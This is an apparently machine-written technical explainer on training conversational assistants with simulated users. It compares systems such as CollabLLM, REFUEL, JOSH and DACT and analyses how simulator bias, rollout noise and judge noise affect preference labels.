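# Using simulated users to continue and compare conversation branches

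## What a comparison of two conversation branches measures

Branch comparison judges which of two replies an AI assistant should give at some point in a conversation. Developers make two copies of the conversation up to that point, add a different reply to each, and continue both for a few turns, with a second language model writing the user's messages. They score how each copy ends, mark the reply that led to the better ending as preferred, and train the assistant on a collection of these preferences. Language models sample their text from a probability distribution, so the same conversation can continue differently each time a developer runs it.

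### Two replies to a vague request

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants help writing a Python function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) with the NLTK library. The request doesn't specify which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors or whether to clean up the text first. In one reply, the assistant writes the function immediately and includes unrequested steps that convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation and common words such as "the". In the other, it asks the user about these choices before writing any code.

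Wu and colleagues compared two replies to a coding request, one that gave code immediately and one that asked the user a question. A language model scoring the replies for helpfulness rated the code higher, since it looks more complete. Scoring by task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored well above the code only when the scoring included simulated further turns. In those turns, the user's answers to the question let the assistant write a function that passed every test. In the conversation that began with code, the user had to correct the assistant's guesses, and the final code still failed.

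The value of a question depends on what the user's answer makes possible, and the user has not yet answered when the question is graded. The value of the immediate code also depends on the user's response, though this is less obvious. A user who did want the common words removed might have been finished after one turn.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary labelling favours "complete but presumptuous answers" because annotators rank candidates for the next turn based on the conversation so far. One of their examples is a question about football, a word that means different sports to different people. They instead postpone the label until the user has answered the clarifying question and the assistant has replied again. They rate a clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer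 they expected, and break ties in favour of answering directly to discourage needless questions.

The *shared prefix* is the part of the conversation that both versions have in common, up to and including a user message. Here it is the request for the function and anything that came before it. A *branch* is one of two or more conversations that share a prefix and differ from a given assistant reply onward. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation of a branch, in which the user and the assistant take turns, and the *window* is the maximum number of further turns in a rollout. The *final score* is the number that a scoring rule assigns to the conversation when the rollout stops. For the function, it could be 1 if the code passes the user's tests and 0 if it fails, perhaps with a deduction for the amount of text the user had to read and write. With a window of zero, only the reply itself is graded.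 If the window ends before the assistant has written any code, a reply that asked a question is still scored as a failure.

### The user as a rule for the next message

From the assistant's side, a user is whatever turns a conversation and a reply into the next message. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) writes this as T(· | s, y), where s is the conversation up to and including the latest user message, y is the assistant's reply, and T gives a probability to each message the user might send next. T uses probabilities because the same person, asked the same thing, might answer in a word or in a paragraph. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the probabilities also depend on the user's own context, such as background and domain knowledge.

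A *simulated user* is a language model that takes the place of T. The developer usually gives it a hidden goal, such as a specification of the finished function. Developers make one by prompting an ordinary assistant model to act as a user (a *role-played simulator*) or by training a model on messages that real people wrote (a *fine-tuned simulator*).

Apart from cost, the reason to use a simulated user is that nobody can rewind a real conversation. A person who has answered a question about tokenizers can't go back and react to getting the code immediately as if they had never been asked. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trial methods, describes the ideal experiment as making two physical copies of a patient and giving each a different treatment. Because that is impossible, trials randomly assign patients to different treatments and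 compare averages. Developers could do the same with real users, but they would need many people to reach the same prefix, and long conversations seldom repeat word for word.

With a language model, the two copies are easy to make. Gao and colleagues call going back to an earlier state "trivially achievable" for text. The developer gives the model the partial conversation again, along with the hidden goal. In this setup, all the model's information about the conversation is in its input, so nothing carries over from one branch to the other. This does not establish how closely two copies of a simulated user resemble two copies of a person.

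### Branch value and branch gap

One rollout shows one way a branch can go. The *branch value* is the average final score over all its possible continuations with a stated kind of user:

Q(s, y) = average of R(s, y, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …)

Here R is the final score, the rule T generates each later user message x₁, x₂, …, and the assistant writes each later reply y₁, y₂, …. The *branch gap*, Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′), is the difference between two such values from the same prefix s.

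Let y be the response that asks about the open points and y′ the response that writes code immediately. Suppose that, with a certain simulated user, 70% of all continuations end in working code after y and 55% after y′. Their values are then 0.70 and 0.55, so asking is better by 0.15. A single pair of rollouts can't show this gap because each rollout scores 0 or 1.

The value of a reply depends on the user who receives it. A user who answers a clarifying question with "just do whatever is normal" gets little out of being asked. The value also depends on the mix of users. If nine in ten people who ask about football mean the same sport, a direct answer about that sport already satisfies those nine, and asking which sport they mean can help at most the remaining one.

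It also depends on how the assistant behaves afterwards, which is easier to overlook. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product with two factors per turn, one for the user's message given the history and one for the assistant's reply to it:

P(conversation) = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the user's message at turn t, aₜ is the assistant's reply, hₜ₋₁ is everything before that turn, and π stands for the assistant's probabilities, so half the factors come from the assistant. If it asks about cleaning the text, then ignores the answer and strips the punctuation anyway, the question wasted a turn. Zhang and colleagues paired every model that could ask questions with the same second model for answering afterwards, so that differences in the results would reflect only the questions. A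 branch value also goes out of date as training changes the assistant, which is why Gao and colleagues sample new rollouts from the current assistant in each round.

### What DPO learns from the comparison

To train on the comparison, developers commonly reduce it to a *preference label*, the mark that records which reply of a pair is chosen and which is rejected. *DPO*, direct preference optimization, is a way of training a model on chosen and rejected replies without first building a separate reward model to score them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it, and recent work still pairs it with simulated users; *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), on film recommendation, is an example. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

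loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | s) / π_ref(y_w | s)] − β log [π(y_l | s) / π_ref(y_l | s)] )

In this formula, y_w is the winning reply and y_l is the losing one. π is the probability that the assistant in training gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy of the model gives it. The constant β controls how close training keeps the assistant to that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the assistant makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than the frozen copy does.

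The DPO loss uses only the sign of the measured gap between the two final scores. It treats a pair with a gap of 0.60 the same as a pair with a gap of 0.01, and it treats a wrongly labeled pair the same as a correctly labeled one. Rafailov and colleagues do give pairs unequal weight during training, but the weight depends on how far the assistant currently ranks the loser above the winner. As a result, a wrongly labeled pair that contradicts what the assistant has correctly learned from other pairs has more influence on training than a pair that agrees. Developers can keep the size of the gap by training on the score difference itself, as Gao and colleagues do.

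### The three parts of a measured gap

So it matters a good deal what can turn that sign around. Write Q_sim for a branch's value with simulated users and Q_real for its value with real users, keeping the assistant, the window and the scoring rule the same. *Simulator bias* is the difference Q_sim − Q_real for a branch. *Rollout noise* is the random variation in a branch's score from one rollout to the next, and its effect on a comparison is to move the measured gap away from the gap in Q_sim. Then, by adding and subtracting,

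measured gap = gap with real users + difference in simulator bias between the branches + rollout noise

With invented numbers for the tokenizing example, the first two terms might look like this:

| | Question first | Code first | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value with simulated users | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Value with real users | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Simulator bias | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

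The simulated user in the table answers whatever the assistant asks, while some real users give up. A developer samples ten rollouts per branch, and six succeed after the question while seven succeed after the immediate code. The measured gap is −0.10, which is the sum of the gap for real users (−0.05), the bias from the simulated user (+0.20) and sampling noise (−0.25). The label is right for real users only because the noise happened to outweigh the bias. With a thousand rollouts per branch, averaging would shrink the noise but leave the other two terms unchanged, so the measured gap would settle near +0.15 and the label would be wrong almost every time.

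Gao and colleagues correctly state that the score difference between two rollouts from a shared prefix is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q. However, this Q is defined for the simulated user in the rollouts, which was Llama-3.1-70B in their experiments. The estimate is unbiased for the sum of the first two terms, and for the first term alone only if the second is zero.

The second term is a *difference* in bias, so a simulated user can be quite unrealistic without affecting it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same customer-service test. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. If that inflation added 0.20 to both branches, it would cancel. It biases the comparison when it favours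 one branch, as it plausibly does when one reply relies on the user's patience and the other does not. Zhou and colleagues measured success over whole tasks rather than over pairs of branches, so their result shows that the bias exists but not how much of it cancels.

Bias can also hide a real gap. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Real customers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A developer trains a simulator on logs in which an earlier assistant offered each item equally often, and labels each conversation by whether it ended in a purchase, which half did. The simulator then produces a 50% purchase rate even for an assistant that always offers the better item. By the same arithmetic, it produces 50% for one that always offers the worse item. The gap between these two assistants with real customers is 0.60 and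 the difference in bias is −0.60, so the simulated gap is zero however many rollouts the developer runs.

People often call both kinds of error confounding, and the literature on trials gives some support for this. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* distinguishes systematic confounding, or confounding "in expectation", from random or "realized" confounding, which arises by chance in a particular trial. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, repeats an example of the second kind from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin flip assigns one patient to the treatment and another to the control. Whatever the outcome, nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the two patients. One rollout per branch has much the same problem, since the simulated user may happen to answer fully in one branch and curtly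 in the other. A few more rollouts do not solve it. Saint-Mont calculates that if half the population has some trait, two groups of five differ by at most one person on that trait only 66% of the time.

Noise and bias are both called error, but they need different remedies. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for environmental reviews, defines systematic error as a consistent deviation that comes from a study's design or conduct, and random error as scatter around the true value, which a larger sample can often reduce. In branch comparison, noise mislabels pairs in both directions, so the mistakes partly offset each other over many similar pairs. A difference in bias tilts the labels the same way in every conversation of that type, so the assistant can learn it as though it were a fact about users. Repeating a comparison with fresh rollouts is a fair check for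 noise but not for bias, because the same simulated user will lean the same way again. Checking for bias requires someone else to play the user.

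## How published systems continue branches with simulated users

The invented example with the tokenizing function uses ten rollouts per branch, which is more than published systems tend to use. Wu and colleagues run three for each candidate reply, and Gao and colleagues run one. Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, don't average over rollouts. They label a reply by whether it is on the path that succeeds first. The three groups also give their simulated users very different instructions, which affects what kind of reply can be preferred.

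### Averaging three short rollouts

CollabLLM (2025) is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that Wu and colleagues trained to help users write documents, write code and solve maths problems. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt contains a hidden goal, which in document writing is a complete published article that the user is supposed to want. The prompt instructs the simulated user to make vague requests at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying from the article. If the assistant asks a clarifying question, the simulated user is instructed to "provide the necessary information".

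For the first batch of training data, GPT-4o plays the assistant. The procedure at each turn is:

1. GPT-4o writes several candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o and the simulated user continue from each candidate three times, for up to two further turns. A turn is one user message and one reply.
3. The scoring rule gives each continued conversation a number. The candidate's score is the average of its three numbers.
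4. The candidates' ranking decides which reply is chosen and which is rejected.
5. The chosen reply and the first turn of its simulated continuation become part of the conversation, and the procedure starts again from there.

Comparing two candidates this way takes up to 12 simulated user messages and 12 further replies. The score of one conversation is

score = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

S measures task success by comparing the final answer with a reference. For code, it is the share that passes its tests; for maths, it is the correctness of the answer; and for documents, it is the BLEU score, which measures how much wording a text shares with the goal article. The middle term penalises the text that the user has to read and write. J is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model for qualities such as how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

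The constant λ sets how much these parts count relative to each other. For code and maths it is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens (word fragments) take half a point off the score, and 2,000 tokens cancel out a correct maths answer. The penalty stops growing beyond 2,000 tokens. The untrained Llama model averaged 3,400 tokens per maths conversation, so shortening a conversation of that length would not reduce the penalty unless it fell below 2,000 tokens. For documents, whose length varies widely, λ is 0.0001.

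Wu and colleagues generated 500 conversations per task this way, each about five turns long. The chosen replies scored an average of 0.29 higher than the rejected ones for code, 0.32 higher for maths and 0.07 higher for documents.

These scores estimate how valuable a reply is when GPT-4o handles the rest of the conversation. The model trained on them is much weaker and may make less use of the user's answer to a good question. Training on this stored data is the *offline* version of DPO. The *online* version starts from the offline model and includes the model being trained in the simulations, so the scores reflect how well that model can use the user's answers.

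| | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passed) | Maths (% correct) | Interactivity: documents / code / maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the best baseline across the three tasks, but the absolute gains are small. On maths, the model trained with online DPO solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25. If the two runs are independent, a difference of eight problems is little more than one standard error. However, scores rose on all three tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

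Interactivity rose by far the most, and it was also the quality that the training score rewarded most directly. The judge that measured it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was told to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains directly on the score instead of on pairs, did better than online DPO on documents (38.5) and code (14.0) but worse on maths (13.0).

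One of the tests needed no simulated user. Abg-CoQA is a set of questions about short stories, each labeled as ambiguous or not. The effect of training the CollabLLM model on coding carried over to this new task, where it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. It also asked more often when there was nothing to clarify, answering 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

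### Regressing on one rollout per branch

REFUEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, starts from an opening request in UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. The developers draw a length H between one and five turns and let the current assistant, at first Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with the simulated user for H turns. They then return to one of those turns at random, have the assistant write a second reply there, and continue the new conversation to turn H. The original and new conversations serve as rollouts for the first and second replies, respectively. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scores both conversations from beginning to end.

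With both draws uniform, a rollout runs for one further turn on average, despite the five-turn limit. In about 46% of pairs, the branching point falls on the last turn, so no user message follows.

Llama-3.1-70B plays the user. Its prompt contains the dialogue, an instruction to pretend to be the user, and the question "What question would you ask next?" This simulated user has no hidden goal, and every message it writes is supposed to be a question, which makes it nearly the opposite of the CollabLLM user. If the assistant asks which sport someone means by football, it will probably get another question back, so asking is unlikely to help.

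Where CollabLLM turns its scores into a ranking, REFUEL fits the assistant to the size of the difference. The derivation begins with a familiar aim in this kind of training, which is to raise the expected score while staying close to the current assistant π_t. The assistant that does this best has a known form:

π_new(y | s) = π_t(y | s) · exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Here Q is the branch value and η controls how far the new assistant may move. Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless for text. But Z(s) depends only on the prefix. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one reply from the equation for another, with the same prefix, makes it disappear:

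(1/η) · ( log [π_new(y | s) / π_t(y | s)] − log [π_new(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s)] ) = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

The left side is, up to a constant, the quantity inside the DPO loss, and the right side is the branch gap. The true gap is unknown, so Gao and colleagues substitute the difference between the two final scores and train the assistant to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Minimizing squared error fits the average of the targets, so the method can work even when single rollouts are very noisy, as long as there are many of them. Each of the two training rounds used about 64,000 dialogues.

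GPT-4 compared each model's dialogues with those of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 test requests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, by turn.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Same regression, last replies only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
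| DPO, last replies only | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The model in the second row is the most useful control. It also learned from fresh dialogues with the simulated user through the same kind of regression, but it trained only on pairs of final replies, with no conversation after them. REFUEL is level with it at the first turn and 2.4 points ahead on average. With 500 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so no single turn is conclusive, but REFUEL leads at every later turn.

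Over all five turns, the 70-billion-parameter Llama is 4.6 points ahead of Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model beats Llama on turns 4 and 5, and Gao and colleagues emphasize this advantage in long dialogues.

They also found that the source of the shared prefix matters. DPO on last replies won 51.6% of comparisons when the earlier turns came from stored dialogues and 53.7% when the current assistant had produced them in conversation with the simulated user. An assistant trained only on other models' histories is never trained to continue from its own. The offline version of CollabLLM has this weakness too, because GPT-4o produced its histories.

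### User questions fixed in advance

Gao and colleagues also tried REFUEL without a simulated user. They sent the assistant the user's messages from existing dialogues in their original order. In the rule T that represents the user, the next message therefore depends on the user's earlier messages but not on the assistant's replies.

With this method, both branches receive the same user messages, so none of the rollout noise comes from the user. No model has to imitate a person, and in one of the two datasets, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, people wrote the messages. The method also takes less compute, since only the assistant generates text.

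This approach loses the user's reaction. In one dialogue that Gao and colleagues print, the user asks for pranks to play on a classmate, the assistant refuses, and the user's next message is "i guess a specific one". That message makes little sense after a refusal. It reads like the answer to a question, presumably one that the assistant asked in the original dialogue.

For the tokenizing request from *CollabLLM*, a fixed list would be even worse. If the assistant asks whether to remove common words, the next message on the list won't contain the answer, so the question only uses up a turn. A reply that provides code immediately is affected less, because a stored follow-up such as "now add error handling" still fits. In the three-part sum, fixed questions remove noise but add a difference in simulator bias, which disadvantages any reply whose value depends on what the user says next. Fixed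 questions are reasonable when the user's next message would be much the same after either reply, as with a student working through a list of exercises.

In this setting, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on the Anthropic dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract. The control, the same regression on last replies, won 80.2% and 73.4%. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones because the reward model was different and GPT-4 judged whole dialogues. But REFUEL's 6.2-point lead over the control on UltraInteract is larger than its lead at any turn in the table above, even though no user reacted to the assistant's replies here. So at least part of what an assistant gains from training on later turns does not come from drawing information out of people. That part may come from building on earlier work, since Gao and colleagues note that in the dialogues from the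 first setting, the other models tended to redo their calculations at every turn, while REFUEL used its earlier results.

### Searching a tree for the first success

Lattimer and colleagues work with assistants that book travel. These assistants succeed by making the right *tool call*, a structured request to a program such as a hotel database. The test environment, ToolWOZ, has seven tools for searching and booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. Each conversation comes with a list of correct calls, and the score is the share of them that the assistant makes. The scoring doesn't use a judge model.

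GPT-4o plays the user. Its prompt contains a list of travel goals, with instructions to reveal them bit by bit and to agree to a booking only when the offer meets all its requirements. It runs at temperature zero, meaning it always picks the most probable next word, while the assistant runs at a high temperature to make its replies differ. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from the assistant.

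JOSH (2024) builds a tree of conversations. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the assistant writes two alternative replies. The simulated user answers each one, and the assistant again writes two alternative replies to each answer. After three rounds there are eight open conversations, which is the *beam size*, the most that the search keeps at once. From then on, the assistant writes one reply per conversation. As soon as the assistant makes a required tool call that it had not yet made, the program drops all the other conversations and starts branching again from that point. The search ends when the assistant has made every required call or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

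Lattimer and colleagues trace the successful path back to the first message and label the assistant's turns on it as good. At each step, they label the assistant's alternative turn in response to the same user message as bad, unless it also led to a correct call. They then train on these labels with KTO, a method related to DPO that takes individual replies marked good or bad and doesn't need them in pairs. Strict pairs are awkward here because a turn can contain several outputs, such as a tool call followed by a message.

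The labels favor turns that lead to the correct call sooner. Suppose one turn searches for a train immediately and happens to use the right day, while its alternative asks for the day first and would have led to the same call one turn later. The program drops the second conversation before that call and labels the question a bad example. It does not average over rollouts to correct this. One of the two opening turns can have up to four of the eight open conversations continuing from it, while a later turn may have only one, but in both cases a single correct call decides the label. Lattimer and colleagues want short conversations, so this bias is partly intended. They also kept only the conversations in which the search found every correct call without errors, 631 out of 926 for Llama-3-8B, so training excluded the hardest requests.

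On 450 test conversations, the share in which Llama-3-8B made all the correct calls rose from 34% to 59%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the good turns alone reached 50%, which suggests that including the rejected alternatives helps, although the two training methods also differ in other ways. PPO with the same simulated user reached 45%. The simulations cost about $100. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the good turns raised its share from 48% to 72%. Beam size hardly mattered, with sizes of 4 and 8 giving the same result and 16 giving 74%. GPT-4o, in its best configuration, went from 83.1% to 84.0%, a gain of four conversations.

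Some of the small model's improvement would have been possible without any user. Llama-3-8B produced wrongly formatted tool calls in 25% of conversations before training and in 1% afterwards. Correct formatting is useful, but it is weak evidence that the assistant learned to handle people.

### Branching the simulated user as well

More recent systems mostly recombine these parts. *Playpen* (2025), an environment for training models on dialogue games, matches each turn of a successful dialogue with an unsuccessful counterpart that has the same preceding history, which yields about 86,000 pairs. *Ask to Be Sure* uses the CollabLLM procedure with two replies per turn and has Claude Sonnet 4 simulate a user looking for a film. It then relabels the pairs by how much a reply and the user's answer together reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the label depends on only one simulated user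 message.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a counsellor for people who want to stop smoking or lose weight. GPT-3.5 plays the patient, using one of 96 profiles, and in a separate role fills in the questionnaires that give the score. Each candidate reply gets one rollout of five messages, three by the patient and two by the counsellor. The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1 on a scale of roughly one to five.

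Baruch and colleagues ran the same training without rollouts and compared the best model from each version. These scored 3.98 with rollouts and 3.78 without, up from 3.45 before training. The difference between the two models is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it is significant on one of the two questionnaires, about the relationship between counsellor and patient (p = 0.03). So most of the improvement came from choosing among replies, and looking ahead added less, as in the REFUEL results.

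*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes DACT, the most thoroughly documented of the newer systems, which also trains a counsellor. The counsellor practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The counsellor and the simulated client are separately trained versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-32B.

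DACT differs from the earlier designs in sampling several user messages after every reply. From a chosen point in the conversation, the coach writes three replies, the client answers each in three ways, the coach writes three replies to each answer, and the client again answers three times, which makes 81 endings. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, marks every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities: encouraging the client's own arguments for change, responding well to arguments against it, and empathy. The value of a reply n is then

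Q(n) = r(n) + γ · (average of Q over the messages that directly follow n)

where r(n) is the reply's own mark and γ gives less weight to later turns. Client messages have a mark of zero and only pass on the value of what comes after them. For one of the first three replies, the formula therefore adds its own mark to a discounted average over nine later coach replies, three after each of three client answers. The final layer of client messages has no coach reply after it and so contributes nothing, as the formula stands.

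One reply beats another if it is at least as good on all three qualities and better on at least one. If each reply is better on some quality, the two don't form a pair. This rule avoids having to weigh empathy against the other two qualities, but it discards some comparisons.

Long and colleagues then use the same trees to train the client with the labels reversed, so the client learns to prefer messages after which the coach does worse. This keeps the comparisons informative. If the client stays the same, the coach soon handles everything it does, all the candidate replies score about equally well, and few pairs remain. But training the client also changes the kind of user for whom the branch values hold, since few real clients choose their words to make a coach fail. By the eighth round, strong emotion dominated 82.5% of the client's messages when Long and colleagues paired it with the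 untrained coach.

### The user in the tests

Most of these results come from tests with the same simulated user used in training. CollabLLM uses GPT-4o-mini as the user in both, REFUEL uses Llama-3.1-70B, and Baruch and colleagues use GPT-3.5 as both patient and judge throughout. A higher score in such a test shows that training improved the assistant's performance with that simulated user, but can't distinguish improvement with users in general from adaptation to one model. Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people.

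Lattimer and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with two other simulated users. One was GPT-4o following transcripts of human customers, and the other was GPT-4-turbo. With the user from training, the average score had risen by 0.16, from 0.63 to 0.79. It rose by 0.09 with the transcript-based user and by 0.22 with GPT-4-turbo. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the user from training, but its size depended heavily on which user was simulated. All three users were also OpenAI models of the same generation.

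The tests by Long and colleagues show a sharper contrast, with nearly all of DACT's advantage in average score coming from the kind of client it had trained against. Against the difficult client from the eighth round of training, DACT averaged 4.25 and GPT-5.5, with the judge's scoring rules in its prompt, averaged 3.33. With three new clients, which GPT-5.4-mini played from prompts, DACT's lead shrank to 0.07 for an emotional client and 0.09 for a resistant one, about the size of the standard errors, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher with an ambivalent one.

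DACT did keep another of its advantages with the new resistant client. The judge marked 0.7% of its sentences as counselling mistakes, such as unsolicited advice, compared with 25.5% of GPT-5.5's. This result relies on the same judging procedure used in training, though a trained practitioner who ranked sample pairs blind mostly agreed with the judge.

The experiment meant to show the benefit of training the client has a related problem. A coach trained with an unchanging client scored only 3.10, but Long and colleagues tested it with the eighth-round client, which DACT had trained with and this coach had not.

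The table sets the designs side by side.

| System | User in training | Rollouts per branch | Length after the reply | How the label arises | User in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REFUEL, Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, no hidden goal | 1 | 0 to 4 turns | Difference between two reward-model scores | Same |
| REFUEL with fixed questions | Messages from stored dialogues | 1 | Up to 4 turns | Same as above | Messages from stored dialogues |
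| JOSH, Lattimer and colleagues | GPT-4o with travel goals, temperature zero | 1 to 4 open conversations, no average | Until a correct tool call or the length limit | On the first successful path or beside it | Same, plus two other simulated users |
| CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with a hidden goal | 3 | Up to 2 turns | Ranking of average scores | Same, plus 201 people |
| DACT, Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, trained along with the coach | 9 for the first replies in a tree | 1 scored turn | At least as good on three qualities, better on one | Client from round 8, plus three new simulated clients |
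| Preference Tree Optimization, Baruch and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with a patient profile | 1 | 5 messages | Best against worst score, if at least 0.1 apart | Same |

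## How chance in the continuation picks the preferred branch

REFUEL and Preference Tree Optimization label each pair of replies using one rollout per branch, and CollabLLM uses three. If a developer repeated the comparison with new rollouts, the other reply would sometimes win. How often this happens depends on how much a branch's score varies between rollouts and how far apart the two branches' true values are.

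### Where the variation comes from

When a developer continues the same branch twice, the simulated user may write different messages. The assistant may also write different later replies, even to the same messages. If a language model scores the ending, it can give the same transcript different scores.

Temperature settings affect how much of the randomness comes from the simulated user and how much from the assistant. Lattimer and colleagues ran the simulated user at temperature zero and the assistant at a high temperature. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) sets the assistant to zero and the user to 0.7, as in τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. Only the second setup samples many of the answers a user might give to the same question.

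Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests assistants that build web software, with a simulated user that comments only after a first attempt fails, so first attempts should come out the same with and without the simulated user. But 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other, although the coding model ran at temperature zero both times. With a second coding model, 104 of 820 tasks changed. Some of this variation may come from the software around the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts and retry rules among the things that make repeated trials differ.

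The amount of noise also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and varied the user model. With GPT-4o as the user, the assistant succeeded in 67.8% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, the success rate was similar, at 67.0%, but the standard deviation was 3.3 points. The paper suggests that results may be more stable when the user and the assistant are similar models. Even if that reduces noise, it doesn't necessarily make the simulated user more like a person.

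### What judging a transcript again can fix

Suppose a developer runs n rollouts per branch and has a model judge each transcript k times. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the branch's average score is then

variance = (V_conv + V_judge / k) / n

V_conv is the variance that comes from the user's messages and the assistant's later replies. V_judge is the variance of the judge's score for one fixed transcript. New rollouts reduce both terms, but judging the same transcripts again reduces only the V_judge term, because the judge reads the same conversation each time, including any curt answer the simulated user happened to give.

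Some published systems have no judge noise to reduce. JOSH counts correct tool calls, and REFUEL uses a reward model, which computes a number from the transcript instead of sampling a verdict. In CollabLLM, repeated judging would reduce noise in the interactivity score and, for maths, in the verdict on the answer. It would not affect the share of code tests passed or the token penalty.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of variation separately. Their test has 258 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools and works with images that a simulated user sends. GPT-5.4 plays the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether the assistant succeeded. The researchers ran all the conversations three times from the beginning. In a separate experiment, they had the judge score one fixed set of transcripts three times. The table gives the standard deviation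 of the success rate, in percentage points.

| Assistant | Whole conversations rerun | Only the judge rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Every new conversation also needs a new verdict, so the first column includes judge noise and should be larger than the second. For Kimi it is smaller, probably because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The experiment therefore can't determine the judge's exact share of the variation, but it suggests that the judge is not a minor source.

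*The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly separated the variation due to generation from the variation due to judging for web pages written by coding models, using a rating scale like the one for chess players. Claude Opus 4.7's rating had a standard deviation of 10.4 points when the pages were written again and 8.5 when the same recorded sessions were scored again. For another model, rescoring gave a standard deviation of 11.4, and judging was the main obstacle to repeatable results. A second verdict takes far less computation than a second conversation, so it is often worth getting, but adding more verdicts soon stops helping.

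Repeated judging also doesn't remove a judge's consistent biases, so a judge biased towards one branch will keep favouring it. Ma and colleagues had three models score the same transcripts. On average, a Qwen judge rated assistants from the Qwen family 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but it rated other assistants only 1.3 points higher.

### Why steady averages can hide noisy pairs

Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of variation are small, which is true for ranking assistants over 258 scenarios. But a preference label comes from a single prefix. If the outcomes of different scenarios vary independently, the noise in one scenario is √258, or about 16, times that in the average. For GPT-5.4, a standard deviation of 1.21 points in the average corresponds to about 0.19 in a single scenario, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. This is consistent with 85% of the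 scenarios always ending the same way and the other 15% being equally likely to succeed or fail.

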